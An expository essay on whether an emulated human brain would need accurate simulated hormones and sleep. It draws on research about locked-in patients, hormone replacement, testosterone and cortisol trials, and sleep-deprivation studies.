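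An emulated person could probably get used to a slow or badly proportioned body, much as people get used to new glasses, because the error would be consistent. Locked-in patients can't adapt this way because they have no movement to learn from. An unpredictable body would be worse for the emulated person, who might feel as if somebody else were moving her limbs. That would be a good reason to be anxious even if nothing was wrong with her simulated heart or hormones.

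### Whether patients' values held or changed

Patients could be content because they still value the same things and have found new ways to pursue them, or because they have stopped valuing what they lost. Researchers call a change in how people judge their own lives a response shift, and Rousseau and colleagues describe three forms of it. Imagine a keen hill walker who becomes locked in:

- **Recalibration** changes her standard of measurement. She now gives +3 to the sort of week she would once have given 0.
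- **Reprioritization** changes how much different things matter to her. She cares less about walking and more about her sister.
- **Reconceptualization** changes her idea of a good life. She used to think it meant independence, and now she thinks it means being understood.

Recalibration could leave her values alone and change only the number she gives. The other two come much closer to a change in values.

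The French surveys tied the scale to each patient's own memories to limit recalibration, but memories can shift too. Bruno and colleagues note that paraplegic patients may remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, which would make the present look worse. The scale also tops out at the best time before the stroke, so a patient can't rate anything afterward as better. *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spanish accountant who had a stroke three months after his wedding. He said the best day of his life was the day he and his wife worked out how he could spell words by blinking.

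Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, cites research suggesting that changed standards of measurement aren't the main reason disabled people rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. Healthy people tend to think only about what a disability would take away, and they underestimate how well they would adapt. Part of that adaptation is finding new goals.

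The Polish interviews provide weak evidence that patients' priorities changed. When patients compared their present lives with the best and worst times they had known, 8 of the 19 gave a rating below zero. But when they rated their satisfaction with the five areas of life they named as most important to them now, only 2 fell below the halfway mark. We would expect this difference if they had come to care more about things they could still have, but the two questionnaires also differ in other ways that might explain it.

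Bruno and colleagues suggest that happy patients may have managed to reorder their needs and values, while unhappy ones can't let go of their old values. If they are right, contentment is partly a sign that a person's values have changed. However, only 21 per cent of their patients spent most of the day on activities they considered important. If most patients had fully adjusted their values to what they could still do, that figure would probably be higher.

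The Spanish accountant's life fits both explanations. Before his stroke he had never thought of writing a book, but he has since written two and takes pride in having helped other people. He also decided to move into a care home because he felt he was a burden on his wife and parents. His concern for his family probably predated the stroke.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask people about their values before and after they became locked in. They can't do this when the cause is an unexpected stroke, but they could with ALS, which usually develops over years. It would be easiest with an emulation, because they could question the original person before the scan. Without those earlier answers, they couldn't tell whether an emulation that said it was perfectly content was content because it no longer cared about its old life. Whether the new values were really its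 own would depend on more than how they differed from the old ones, including whether they lasted and whether the emulation endorsed them.

This already matters when families make medical decisions for patients who can't make their own. The usual rule is to follow what the patient wanted before the injury. In *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, Graham (2020) argues that this is a mistake for patients who are aware but can't respond, because their values may have changed since. He thinks families should consider how the patient is likely to experience life now.

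### Patients who can't answer

Some locked-in patients can't move even their eyes. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* explains that people with advanced ALS risk losing all muscle control, including of the eyes, after which they can't communicate at all. They can't say whether they are happy, so surveys leave out the people with the most complete loss of movement.

*Probing consciousness in a sensory-disconnected paralyzed patient* (Rohaut, Raimondo and colleagues, 2017) describes a paralysed 63-year-old man who, after a stroke, was also deaf and could barely see or feel touch. He was therefore closer than most locked-in patients to an emulation cut off from its surroundings. Doctors had classed him as vegetative, but a computer analysis of his brain's electrical activity gave a 71 per cent probability that he was at least minimally conscious. About a week later, he began to look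 up or down when somebody showed him a large arrow. He still couldn't follow written instructions or describe his mood.

A few unresponsive patients have managed to say more. Graham describes a man who had seemed vegetative for 12 years until he answered researchers' questions by imagining different activities in a brain scanner. He told them that he wasn't in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television. His answers don't show how other patients feel, but they make it harder to assume that all such patients are miserable.

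An emulation whose body didn't respond could be as silent as a patient with locked-in syndrome. Its programmers could record every emulated neuron, which no doctor can do with a patient, but they would still have to infer from the recordings how the emulation felt.

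## Whether hormones change values or only moods

Spinal injury and locked-in syndrome mainly interrupt nerves, so most hormones still reach the brain through the blood. In people whose glands have failed, the nerves usually work, but the blood lacks one or more hormones that the brain normally receives. Doctors and researchers also change hormone levels on purpose, sometimes with a single dose and sometimes for years.

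A wrong hormone level might only make an emulated person tired or gloomy. A more worrying possibility is that it could make them greedier or more reckless and they would see nothing wrong with the change.

### How a hormone acts on the brain

Cortisol and the sex hormones can enter the brain because they dissolve in fat. But most cortisol in the blood is bound to carrier proteins and has no effect while bound. *Chronotherapy based on modified-release hydrocortisone to restore the physiological cortisol diurnal rhythm* puts the free share at about 10 per cent. The main carrier fills up when total cortisol passes roughly 550 nanomoles per litre, and the free share then rises. A body simulator that tracked only the total would therefore underestimate the effect of a large surge.

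In the brain, cortisol binds to receptors, the molecules through which cells respond to it. Some effects appear within minutes. According to *Ultradian rhythmicity of plasma cortisol* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2018), cortisol can quickly increase the number of receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, at the connections between neurons. This makes the receiving neurons easier to excite. *Transcriptional and cell type profiles of cortical brain regions* suggests that other fast effects involve neurons that release GABA, the main inhibitory messenger.

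Slower effects depend on genes. Receptors inside the cell bind cortisol or testosterone, attach to the DNA and change how much of certain proteins the cell makes. These proteins take hours or days to build up, and they can outlast the rise in the hormone. An emulated neuron would need both the fast and the slow responses. If it had only the fast ones, the emulation would probably get lasting moods wrong, even with a perfect body simulator.

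The brain also controls the glands. For cortisol, the body's daily clock or a threat activates neurons in the hypothalamus, which signal the pituitary, a small gland just below the brain. The pituitary releases a hormone called ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands above the kidneys produce cortisol. Cortisol then inhibits the hypothalamus and the pituitary, which limits the response.

This loop partly answers Sandberg's worry in Gizmodo about working out what affects hormone production. A faithful brain emulation would include the hypothalamus, so programmers would need to simulate a pituitary and adrenal glands that responded correctly to the brain's signals, rather than write a rule for how much cortisol an insult should cause.

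### One day of cortisol

A simulator can calculate the level of cortisol by adding what the glands produce and subtracting what the body clears:

change in level per hour = production per hour − (0.69 ÷ half-life in hours) × level

*Sparse System Identification of Leptin Dynamics in Women With Obesity* uses a slightly fuller version, in which cortisol builds up in the adrenal glands before entering the blood. In *A quantitative modeling framework to understand the physiology of the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis*, Bindellini, Michelet and colleagues (2024) fitted a much more detailed model to blood samples from 29 healthy men. Their estimates of how fast the body clears cortisol and how widely it spreads imply a half-life of about an hour.

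In this example, the morning cortisol peak of 89 nanograms per millilitre and evening low of 18 come from a group of Indian women in *Population pharmacodynamic modeling of intramuscular and oral dexamethasone and betamethasone effects*, and the other levels are invented. Suppose an emulated man has a daily average of 50 and a level of 40 at three in the afternoon. He then argues with his brother for half an hour, and his simulated glands produce an extra 60 nanograms per millilitre per hour. About 71 per cent of any cortisol remains after half an hour, so by the end of the argument the extra amount is (60 ÷ 0.69) × (1 − 0.71), or about 25. This extra cortisol then halves every hour. For simplicity, the table ignores any other change in his cortisol during the argument and the hour after it.

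| Time | With a daily rhythm and stress response | Fixed at the daily average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | 89 | 50 |
| 3 p.m., before the argument | 40 | 50 |
| 3.30 p.m., end of the argument | 65 | 50 |
| 4.30 p.m. | 53 | 50 |
| 10 p.m. | 18 | 50 |

With the fixed level, his brain would get the right total over 24 hours but the wrong amount at almost any time. It would have little more than half the usual amount when he woke up and nearly three times the usual amount at bedtime. The argument could still make him angry and his simulated heart pound, but it would have no hormonal after-effect. Cortisol also binds to two types of receptor. It binds more strongly to one, which responds even at low levels, than to the other, which responds mainly to peaks. A constant level would keep the second type about equally active day and night.

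The feedback would also fail. After an argument, extra cortisol normally inhibits the hypothalamus and pituitary, but here the inhibition would stay constant whatever the brain did.

The simulator with a rhythm and a stress response would avoid most of these problems, but a smooth daily curve would still lack the short pulses in which real glands release cortisol. Bindellini and colleagues' model includes feedback and a clock, with surges of ACTH at about 6.18 and 11.48 in the morning, but it wouldn't be enough by itself either, because nothing in it corresponds to being upset.

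### The same dose in a different pattern

Kalafatakis and colleagues tested whether the pattern of cortisol replacement matters when the daily dose stays the same. They gave 15 healthy young men a drug that blocks cortisol production and replaced the hormone on three schedules, each lasting five days, in random order. One was a smooth infusion that followed cortisol's daily rhythm, another followed the same rhythm in pulses every three hours, and the third was a tablet three times a day.

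The men were about 5 percentage points worse at recognizing negative facial expressions with the pulses than with the smooth infusion. Antidepressants have a similar effect on healthy people, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign. On a hard memory task, the 13 men in the analysis averaged 86 per cent with the pulses and 79 per cent with the smooth infusion, but the difference could have been due to chance. Average mood was about the same on the two infusions and slightly worse on tablets, with negative mood averaging 22 out of 100 on tablets and 19 on the pulses.

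The pattern also seemed to affect when the men felt good. In *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2021), the same volunteers felt more vigorous in the morning on the smooth infusion, but their mood worsened over the day. With the pulses, they were more tired in the morning and in a better mood by evening. This part of the research was exploratory, and a sample of 15 is small for such detailed comparisons.

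None of the three schedules kept cortisol flat around the clock, so a simulator that held cortisol at its daily average would be further from normal than anything these men experienced. But the men were in the experiment for only days at a time, and researchers measured their moods and reactions, not their values.

### Living with replacement cortisol

People with adrenal insufficiency make too little cortisol, and their levels permanently follow an unnatural pattern. Severe deficiency is fatal without treatment. Most patients take tablets two or three times a day, with larger doses when they are ill, and their levels swing between too high and too low. *Patients with Hypocortisolism Treated with Continuous Subcutaneous Hydrocortisone Infusion (CSHI)* notes that many still report fatigue and a poorer quality of life. Kalafatakis and colleagues also list apathy and low motivation.

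The PULSES trial tested whether better timing would help. According to the University of Bristol's *First-of-its kind hormone replacement treatment shows promise in patient trials*, the six-week trial compared ordinary tablets with a pump that released cortisol in pulses, in 20 patients. *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* reports that the pump reduced fatigue and improved positive mood. The pump made no difference to working memory. The main test measured recognition of facial expressions, and HealthDay's *Pulsatile Subcutaneous Pump Benefits Primary Adrenal Insufficiency* (2023) reports no change at week six.

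The two most striking results from the healthy men, on faces and memory, didn't carry over to patients. The pulses also made the healthy men more tired in the morning but made the patients less tired. Mood and energy seem to depend on the timing of cortisol, but nobody yet knows which timing is best.

Other attempts to improve the timing have had mixed results. *Health-related quality of life and patterns of psychological vulnerability*, a systematic review of Addison's disease (an autoimmune form of adrenal insufficiency), covers eight trials of cortisol replacement. Changing the treatment had no significant benefit in several of them, but slow-release tablets and continuous infusion more often improved quality of life. Some of the remaining fatigue may come from the illness itself or from a lack of other adrenal hormones.

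Apathy is harder to interpret than fatigue. A woman who stops phoning her friends may seem, perhaps even to herself, to care about them less. But if she starts again soon after a change in her medication, she probably cared about them all along and lacked the energy to call.

### Why thyroid hormone is easier to replace

The essay *Embodied Brain* noted that medication usually relieves the depression and forgetfulness caused by an underactive thyroid. An overactive thyroid can instead make people restless and irritable. Relatives may easily mistake either condition for a change of character.

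Hormone replacement works better for the thyroid than for the adrenal glands partly because thyroxine, the hormone in the usual thyroid tablets, stays in the blood much longer than cortisol. Thyroxine has a half-life of about a week, so a patient who takes a tablet every morning loses only about 9 per cent of the hormone in their blood before the next dose. With a half-life of one hour, cortisol falls by more than 99 per cent in eight hours. A programmer could therefore set thyroxine to a constant and come close to what a healthy body does, but a constant would be a much worse approximation for cortisol.

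A minority of patients on thyroxine remain tired or low even when their blood tests look normal. The effects of a deficiency also depend on age, since a baby with too little thyroid hormone can suffer permanent intellectual disability, whereas an adult usually recovers with treatment. Hormones can therefore have lasting effects on a brain, but an emulation of an adult would start with a brain that had already passed through that early period.

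### A hormone that doctors didn't replace

Oxytocin is harder to replace because doctors don't routinely test for its absence. The neurons that make it are in the hypothalamus, beside those that make vasopressin, which helps the kidneys retain water. Tumours, surgery or inflammation can destroy the vasopressin neurons, leaving patients constantly thirsty. The drug desmopressin controls the thirst, but many patients remain anxious and find it hard to describe their feelings.

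Atila, Holze and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin in response to MDMA provocation test*, suspected that these patients also lacked oxytocin. An ordinary blood test can't settle this, because oxytocin comes in pulses and disappears quickly. The researchers therefore gave MDMA (ecstasy), which normally triggers a large release of oxytocin, to 15 patients and 15 healthy people of similar age, sex and build. The typical results were very different:

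| Measure (median) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level of anxiety (20 to 80) | 41 | 28 |
| Difficulty identifying and describing feelings (20 to 100) | 47 | 30 |
| Symptoms of depression (0 to 63) | 6 | 1 |
| Oxytocin before the drug (picograms per millilitre) | 60 | 77 |
| Largest rise in oxytocin after the drug | 66 | 659 |

The healthy people also felt the trust, happiness and openness that MDMA is known for, while the patients felt much less of these. The drug lowered anxiety only in the healthy people.

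Just before taking MDMA, the patients felt about as anxious as the healthy people, with anxiety scores of 31 and 30. But the two groups differed in how anxious they usually felt, which is closer to a personality trait. The patients' scores may understate the problem, because Atila and colleagues excluded anyone with a major psychiatric disorder.

That doesn't prove that missing oxytocin made the patients anxious. Seven also lacked other pituitary hormones, several had had tumours, and a chronic illness can make anyone anxious. MDMA also affects other brain chemicals, including serotonin. However, *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency (central diabetes insipidus)* (Atila, Leibnitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that patients without other pituitary deficiencies have similar psychological symptoms.

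A better test would be to restore the hormone. The 2023 paper describes a six-year-old who became withdrawn after pituitary surgery and lost interest in physical contact with the family. After treatment with an oxytocin nasal spray, the child began playing with them again. This is only one case, and children can recover from surgery for many reasons. The 2026 paper describes a larger trial in which patients will take either oxytocin or a placebo for 28 days. The researchers will measure the patients' usual anxiety and ask someone close to them to rate their social and emotional behaviour. Ratings from someone who knows the person well would also be useful for assessing an emulation.

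The neurons that make oxytocin are in the brain, so a brain model that left out oxytocin would have a deficit much like these patients' even if it simulated the glands perfectly.

### One dose of testosterone

Experiments with extra testosterone come closer to measuring values, because they often ask people to choose between their own gain and someone else's. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) gave testosterone to 25 men and found them 27 per cent less generous to strangers than when they took a placebo. If that were generally true, a programmer could make an emulated man noticeably less generous by changing one number, his simulated testosterone level.

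A much larger trial casts doubt on this. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men a nasal gel containing either testosterone or a placebo. The testosterone dose typically raises levels in the blood by 60 to 80 per cent. Half an hour later, when levels should have been near their peak, the men began a series of games and choices with real money. They divided $10 with a stranger, decided how much to trust somebody with an investment, gave to charity and chose between safe and risky bets.

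The researchers wrote down nine predictions before looking at the data, and the data supported none of them. When a stranger could reject the offer, men on testosterone offered about 5 cents more on average. When the stranger had no say, men on testosterone gave about 4 cents less. Both differences are well within what chance would produce. For eight of the predictions, the trial provides strong evidence that any effect in the predicted direction is small, no larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the task.

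Earlier studies with positive results had between 24 and 118 participants and disagreed about the direction of the effect. One found that testosterone made women's offers more generous, while Zak and colleagues found that it made men's less generous. With so few people and so many things to measure, some apparently significant results will arise by chance.

Men who thought they had received testosterone made somewhat lower offers, so belief may have had a slight effect, about a fifth as large as in an earlier study of women. An emulated man told that his testosterone had just risen might act on his idea of what testosterone does.

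The trial doesn't rule out other effects of a dose of testosterone. Other experiments have found that it changes how the amygdala responds to threats within an hour, and Dreber and colleagues cite work in which the same dose affected aggression and dehumanization, the tendency to see others as less than human. In *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men’s preference for status goods*, Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) found that it made men keener on goods that signal status. Dividing $10 with a stranger is also a narrow test of character. Somebody could play fairly in a laboratory and still treat his family worse than before.

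### Cortisol and risk

Short rises in cortisol have equally inconsistent effects on choices. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* reviews experiments in which people took more financial risks after 100 milligrams of cortisol and chose riskier gambles after 40. But some smaller doses had no effect, and 10 milligrams made people more cautious about possible gains. Riis Vestergaard et al. (2018) found that a dose could make people more impatient for money, but not when they were tested 195 minutes later. A change that fades in an afternoon is a passing state, so we can learn little about values from it.

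A sustained rise in cortisol may have more effect than a brief one. *Understanding Risky Behavior* describes London traders whose average cortisol rose by 68 per cent over about a week as the market became more volatile. It also describes an eight-day trial with 36 participants that compared a brief rise with a prolonged one. Participants became more cautious with money after the prolonged rise but not after the first dose. However, *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* points out that taking cortisol several times a day changes its daily rhythm as well as its level, so either change could have made them more cautious.

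In Cushing's disease, cortisol stays too high for months or years, and patients often become depressed and have trouble thinking clearly. A depressed person may well be more cautious with money, but this could be because they expect everything to go badly rather than because they have come to value safety more.

### Months and years of different sex hormones

Single-dose trials can't reveal the slow effects of hormones on genes and habits. Dreber and colleagues know of only one earlier trial of longer exposure, in which 200 menopausal women took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. It too found no effect on economic choices, though it was less able to detect a small one. Dreber and colleagues also cite a study of 1,002 people that measured testosterone in hair, which reflects exposure over a longer period than a blood sample. People with more testosterone weren't noticeably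 more or less generous or trusting.

Testosterone at birth doesn't seem to predict much either. *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* found one significant link, and it was the opposite of what was expected. People with more testosterone at birth were less willing to compete instead of taking a fixed rate of pay.

Long-term treatment has clearer effects on mood and desire. Men whose bodies make too little testosterone had better moods and erections after treatment with the gel that Dreber and colleagues later used. Prostate cancer treatment can instead remove nearly all of a man's testosterone for months or years. Most men then lose much of their sexual desire, and many become tired or have hot flushes. Some also become depressed, although having cancer could also explain that.

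These patients are probably the closest living equivalent to Hanson's emulated workers with suppressed sexuality. A husband on the treatment may stop wanting sex but love his wife as much as before, and the loss may upset him because he still values that part of their marriage.

Hormone therapy for gender transition also lasts for years. Sexual desire often rises on testosterone and falls, at least at first, when drugs suppress testosterone. Changes in personality would be harder to attribute to the hormones. Someone may score as calmer or more outgoing after a year because they are relieved at how their body has changed, or because other people treat them differently. Researchers also can't keep the treatment secret for long, since testosterone soon deepens the voice.

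Puberty is the best reason to think that hormones can eventually alter what people care about. Few ten-year-olds care about romance as much as they will at 16, and sex hormones presumably contribute to the change. But children's brains and social lives are also developing during those years, so hormones aren't the only cause. An emulated adult would already have been through puberty, but somebody would have to decide whether and when to simulate it for an emulated child.

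### Whether a simple hormone model would do

Hormones clearly affect energy, mood and sexual desire in adults. They may also affect traits, since a person who is anxious for as long as they lack oxytocin has something very like an anxious temperament. There is much less evidence that hormones directly change an adult's values. The largest trial found no effect on generosity or fairness, and in the other cases a loss of energy, hope or desire explains the behaviour about as well as a change in values would.

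The evidence is weaker for long exposures than for short ones, partly because almost nobody has asked patients about their values before and after treatment. A change in what people want could also change what they value. A man who goes without sexual desire for 20 years may come to believe that it was never very important.

Hormone replacement therapy gives some support to the claim that a simple hormone model would be enough. Millions of people take a fixed daily dose of thyroxine and live much as they did before. People with adrenal insufficiency can live for decades on a crude copy of the cortisol rhythm, and as far as anyone can tell they remain the same people, though often more tired. It is reasonable to expect the same of an emulated person whose simulated glands were roughly right.

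Even a simple body simulator would have to treat each hormone differently. Thyroxine could probably be held constant, while cortisol would need a daily rhythm and a link to the emulated brain's response to stress. The simulator would also have to get every hormone right at once, including any that affect one another. Most patients on hormone replacement need only one or a few hormones, because their other glands still work.

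Engineers could easily leave out a hormone. For decades, doctors gave people with vasopressin deficiency a drug for their obvious thirst but didn't replace the oxytocin that many of them probably lacked too. Engineers who checked only a simulated body's temperature, heart rate and blood pressure could make the same mistake. The emulated person might then be anxious for years, and everyone, including the person, might blame the shock of being uploaded.

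## Whether an emulated brain must sleep and what sleep loss does to emotion and judgment

Even with a perfect simulated body, a faithful copy of a brain would presumably get sleepier through the day and recover overnight, as the original did. Whether it would actually need sleep depends on why brains sleep, which researchers still disagree about. Some explanations involve the upkeep of living cells, which software wouldn't need. Others involve the way a network of neurons learns, and if these are right, a copy of the network would need sleep too.

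If programmers copied a woman's signals of tiredness without the process that normally clears them, they could therefore leave her emulation needlessly exhausted. If they switched the signals off, she could feel fresh while her memory and temper got worse.

### What makes a brain sleepy

The best-known cause of sleepiness is adenosine, a chemical that neurons produce as they use energy. It builds up during the day and quietens the neurons that keep a person awake. Caffeine blocks its receptors. An emulation would include adenosine only if programmers modelled it, and without it an emulated woman might feel much as she would after several cups of coffee. But she might still need sleep, as people who drink coffee do.

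A more recent explanation concerns mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to turn food into ATP, the cell's fuel. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) kept fruit flies awake for a night and then examined a small group of neurons that put flies to sleep. The activity of 122 genes in these neurons had changed, and almost all the genes that had become more active were involved in producing ATP.

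The researchers think this results from how the sleep-control neurons use energy. While a fly is awake, these neurons are relatively quiet and use little ATP, so ATP builds up, reaching about 1.2 times the rested level after a night without sleep. The mitochondria still receive electrons from food but need fewer of them. Some of the surplus leaks out and reacts with oxygen, and the products damage fats in the cell's membranes. A protein attached to one of the neuron's potassium channels detects the damage and makes the neuron fire more readily, which puts the fly to sleep. In the University of Oxford's *Time to sleep*, the researchers compare the cells to circuit breakers.

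The researchers tested this by changing the supply of electrons and the demand for them. Flies slept less when an extra protein in their sleep-control neurons made mitochondria waste energy and so use up more electrons. They slept more when a light-driven pump powered ATP production, which left more electrons unused. In earlier experiments, giving the surplus electrons a harmless way out had also reduced the need for sleep.

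Gero Miesenböck, the senior researcher, told The Scientist (*Animals Sleep Because Electrons Leak*) that he expects the same of mammals, but that this "needs to be proven". People with mitochondrial diseases often feel overwhelmingly tired, which fits the theory, although these diseases affect much of the body.

Software doesn't use oxygen, so an emulation would have no leaking electrons and no damaged membranes. If preventing that damage were the only reason for sleep, an emulated mind could in principle do without sleep. But if the emulation included the sleep-control neurons, programmers would still have to give their damage sensor some value. If they froze it at its level at the time of the scan, a man scanned after a sleepless night might stay exhausted indefinitely.

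An emulation would also copy the sleep-control circuit itself. Hasenhuetl, Sarnataro and colleagues (2026), in *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure*, found that some of the fly's sleep-control neurons switch between firing and silence about once every one to five seconds. Neurons on the left and right sides inhibit each other, so they tend to fire alternately. These oscillations get stronger as the need for sleep grows, partly because the neurons become more excitable.

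When the researchers used light to make these neurons fire in bursts, the flies fell asleep. The same number of flashes spread evenly had less effect or none. An accurate emulation of such a circuit would also be able to cause sleep, but one that matched only the average firing rate might not.

### What learning does to synapses

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that the brain needs sleep because it learns while awake. In their theory, a day's experience strengthens more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it weakens. Stronger synapses take up more space and use more energy, and if they kept growing they would eventually leave little room for new learning. During sleep the brain weakens many of them again while preserving the differences in strength that matter for memory.

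In 2017, their group measured nearly 7,000 synapses in mice with an electron microscope. The area of contact between neurons was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after waking, although the largest synapses hardly changed. A contact that had shrunk by 18 per cent would have to grow by 22 per cent to recover. If synapses grew by that much every day and never shrank, they would be four times their original size within a week. They would probably reach a limit well before then, but even a small daily imbalance could add up quickly.

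An emulation wouldn't run out of space or energy in the same way. But if it used the brain's rules for learning, its synapses would still get stronger during the day, and some of its neurons might become too easy to excite. Programmers could avoid this by stopping the synapses from changing at all, but then the emulated mind couldn't form lasting memories.

| Proposed reason for sleep | What changes while awake | Could software leave it out? |
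|---|---|---|
| Adenosine | A chemical that causes sleepiness builds up | Yes, but this might remove only the signal |
| Leaking electrons | Damage builds up in sleep-control neurons | Yes, if the damage sensor gets a sensible value |
| A sleep-control circuit | Slow waves get stronger | Only by altering the copied network |
| Learning | Many synapses get stronger | Only by stopping learning or correcting the synapses some other way |

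These explanations can all be partly right. Sarnataro and colleagues suspect that sleep first evolved for metabolic reasons and that animals later used it for synapses and memory as well. If so, an emulation with no metabolic need for sleep might still need it for those later functions.

Some artificial networks have had a similar problem. In 2020, Watkins and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks of simulated spiking neurons to represent unlabeled images. The networks became unstable after long periods of learning. Periods of noise that rose and fell in slow waves, loosely imitating deep sleep, made them stable again.

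Later work has concentrated on memory. A network that learns one task and then another often loses the ability to do the first. Tadros and colleagues (2022) added a sleep-like phase in which the network received noisy input and adjusted its connections by a simple local rule. The network then recovered much of what it had seemed to forget. Both kinds of network were far simpler than a brain, and engineers have other ways to stabilize a network or protect its memories. These experiments suggest that a learning system may need time away from new input, but they don't show that it needs eight hours of human sleep.

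### Sleep pressure after 16 and 40 hours awake

The two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982, describes when people sleep but does not settle what causes sleep. It combines sleep pressure with the brain's daily clock, which makes people more or less sleepy at different hours. Borbély (2022) recounts in *The two-process model of sleep regulation* that the idea came partly from recordings of slow brain waves, which are strongest at the start of sleep and then fade. These waves start out stronger after a missed night.

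The version in *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* measures sleep pressure on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving its equations gives:

pressure while awake = 1 − (1 − pressure on waking) × e^(−hours awake ÷ 18.2)

pressure while asleep = pressure at bedtime × e^(−hours asleep ÷ 4.2)

Sleep pressure falls much faster during sleep than it builds up during waking. While a person is awake, the gap between their sleep pressure and the maximum shrinks by 63 per cent every 18.2 hours. While they are asleep, the pressure itself falls by 63 per cent every 4.2 hours. These time constants come from an experiment with eight healthy people.

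Suppose an emulated woman normally sleeps for eight hours and stays awake for 16. Under these equations, her pressure settles into a daily cycle between 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. If she then stays up, it rises as follows:

| Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Pressure after eight hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | – |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

If she got up at seven in the morning, she would have been awake for 16 hours at eleven that night and 40 hours at eleven the next night. Her daily clock would have about the same effect both times, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.90 comes from the missed night. According to the model, she could make up for it with about nine and a half hours of sleep, only an hour and a half more than usual.

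Suppose a programmer holds her sleep pressure at zero. In this model, sleepiness is the pressure minus 0.1333 times the state of the daily clock, which swings between roughly −1 and 1, so her sleepiness would never go above about 0.13. An ordinary person reaches that level less than an hour after getting up, if the clock's effect is neutral. She might feel slightly sleepier at night, but she would never feel a strong need to sleep.

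A brain contains no single quantity called sleep pressure. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* notes that researchers don't usually tie the variables in sleep models to specific physiological measures. To suppress sleep pressure, a programmer would have to choose something specific to keep low, such as adenosine or the firing of the sleep-control neurons, and the synapses could still go on changing.

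Slow brain waves are strong when sleep pressure is high, and researchers used them to estimate the model's time constants. If a programmer kept the pressure at zero, the woman might have hardly any slow waves even if she slept. If the waves help restore her synapses, she would lose that benefit too.

The model also predicts the effects of prolonged short sleep poorly. If she slept for only four hours a night, her sleep pressure at bedtime would level off within a few days at about 0.77, much the same as after 24 hours awake. But Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) found that people's attention kept getting worse over two weeks with four or six hours in bed a night. The basic two-process model would therefore probably underestimate how much sleep an emulation needs.

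### How lost sleep changes mood

An emulation that still needed sleep but didn't get it would probably become less cheerful. In *Sleep loss and emotion*, Palmer, Bower and colleagues combined 154 experiments on 5,717 healthy people. Participants stayed awake all night, slept fewer hours than usual or had their sleep interrupted. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. A minus sign means a decrease.

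| Measure | No sleep | Shortened sleep | Interrupted sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | −0.86 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Negative mood | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | 0.63 | 0.57 | No studies |
| Arousal by emotional pictures or events | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

An effect of −0.86 means that the average person after a night without sleep is in a less positive mood than about 80 per cent of rested people. *The new science of sleep* cites two other meta-analyses with similar results, including a drop of 0.94 in positive mood and a rise of 0.45 in negative mood. Sleep loss therefore seems to reduce pleasure and energy more than it increases anger or sadness.

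Some of the measured drop in positive mood may just be tiredness. On one common questionnaire, which measures positive mood by whether people feel lively and full of pep, the effect of total sleep deprivation was −1.14. On other questionnaires it was −0.76, which is still large. The figures for arousal are less certain because they come from only two to four studies for each type of sleep loss.

Longer sleep loss doesn't always have a larger effect. Positive mood had already dropped in people awake for little more than 18 hours, and further hours awake made no clear difference. Anxiety rose until about 30 hours and negative mood until about 60. The participants' average age was about 24, and we can infer little from the experiments about how an older person would respond, let alone someone who had gone without sleep for years.

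The type of sleep lost may also matter. People found emotional pictures and events more unpleasant after losing rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, than after losing deep slow-wave sleep (effects of 0.35 and 0.09, respectively). An emulation that had only slow-wave sleep might therefore maintain its synapses but still find emotional events slightly more unpleasant than before.

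Short sleep over many nights can also make a later missed night worse. In *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing*, Groeger, Lo and colleagues (2022) had 36 people spend one week in a laboratory with six hours in bed each night, and another week with ten. After each week they stayed awake for about 40 hours. During the week of short nights they felt less attentive, but there was only weak evidence that they became more hostile. During the 40 hours awake, all their positive moods fell, and they became more fearful and hostile. Their positive moods during this time were lower after the week of short nights than after the week of long ones.

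Living in the laboratory also reduced people's positive moods over the week, whether they had six hours in bed or ten. An emulation confined to a dull virtual room might have the same problem, and its programmers could easily mistake it for an effect of sleep loss.

### Whether tired people lose control of their emotions

A popular explanation of how a bad night affects emotion is that the prefrontal cortex loses control of the amygdala. This idea goes back to *The human emotional brain without sleep* (2007), a brain-imaging study by Yoo and colleagues. The experiment compared people who had missed a night's sleep with people who had slept, while both groups looked at increasingly disturbing pictures. Scientific American reported that the tired group's amygdalas were 60 per cent more active in response to the more gruesome pictures. In the rested group, amygdala activity was more closely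 linked to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps put emotions in context.

In *Sleep Debt Elicits Negative Emotional Reaction through Diminished Amygdala-Anterior Cingulate Functional Connectivity* (2013), Motomura, Kitamura and colleagues found something similar in 14 men after five days with four hours in bed a night. The link between the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, another control area, had weakened.

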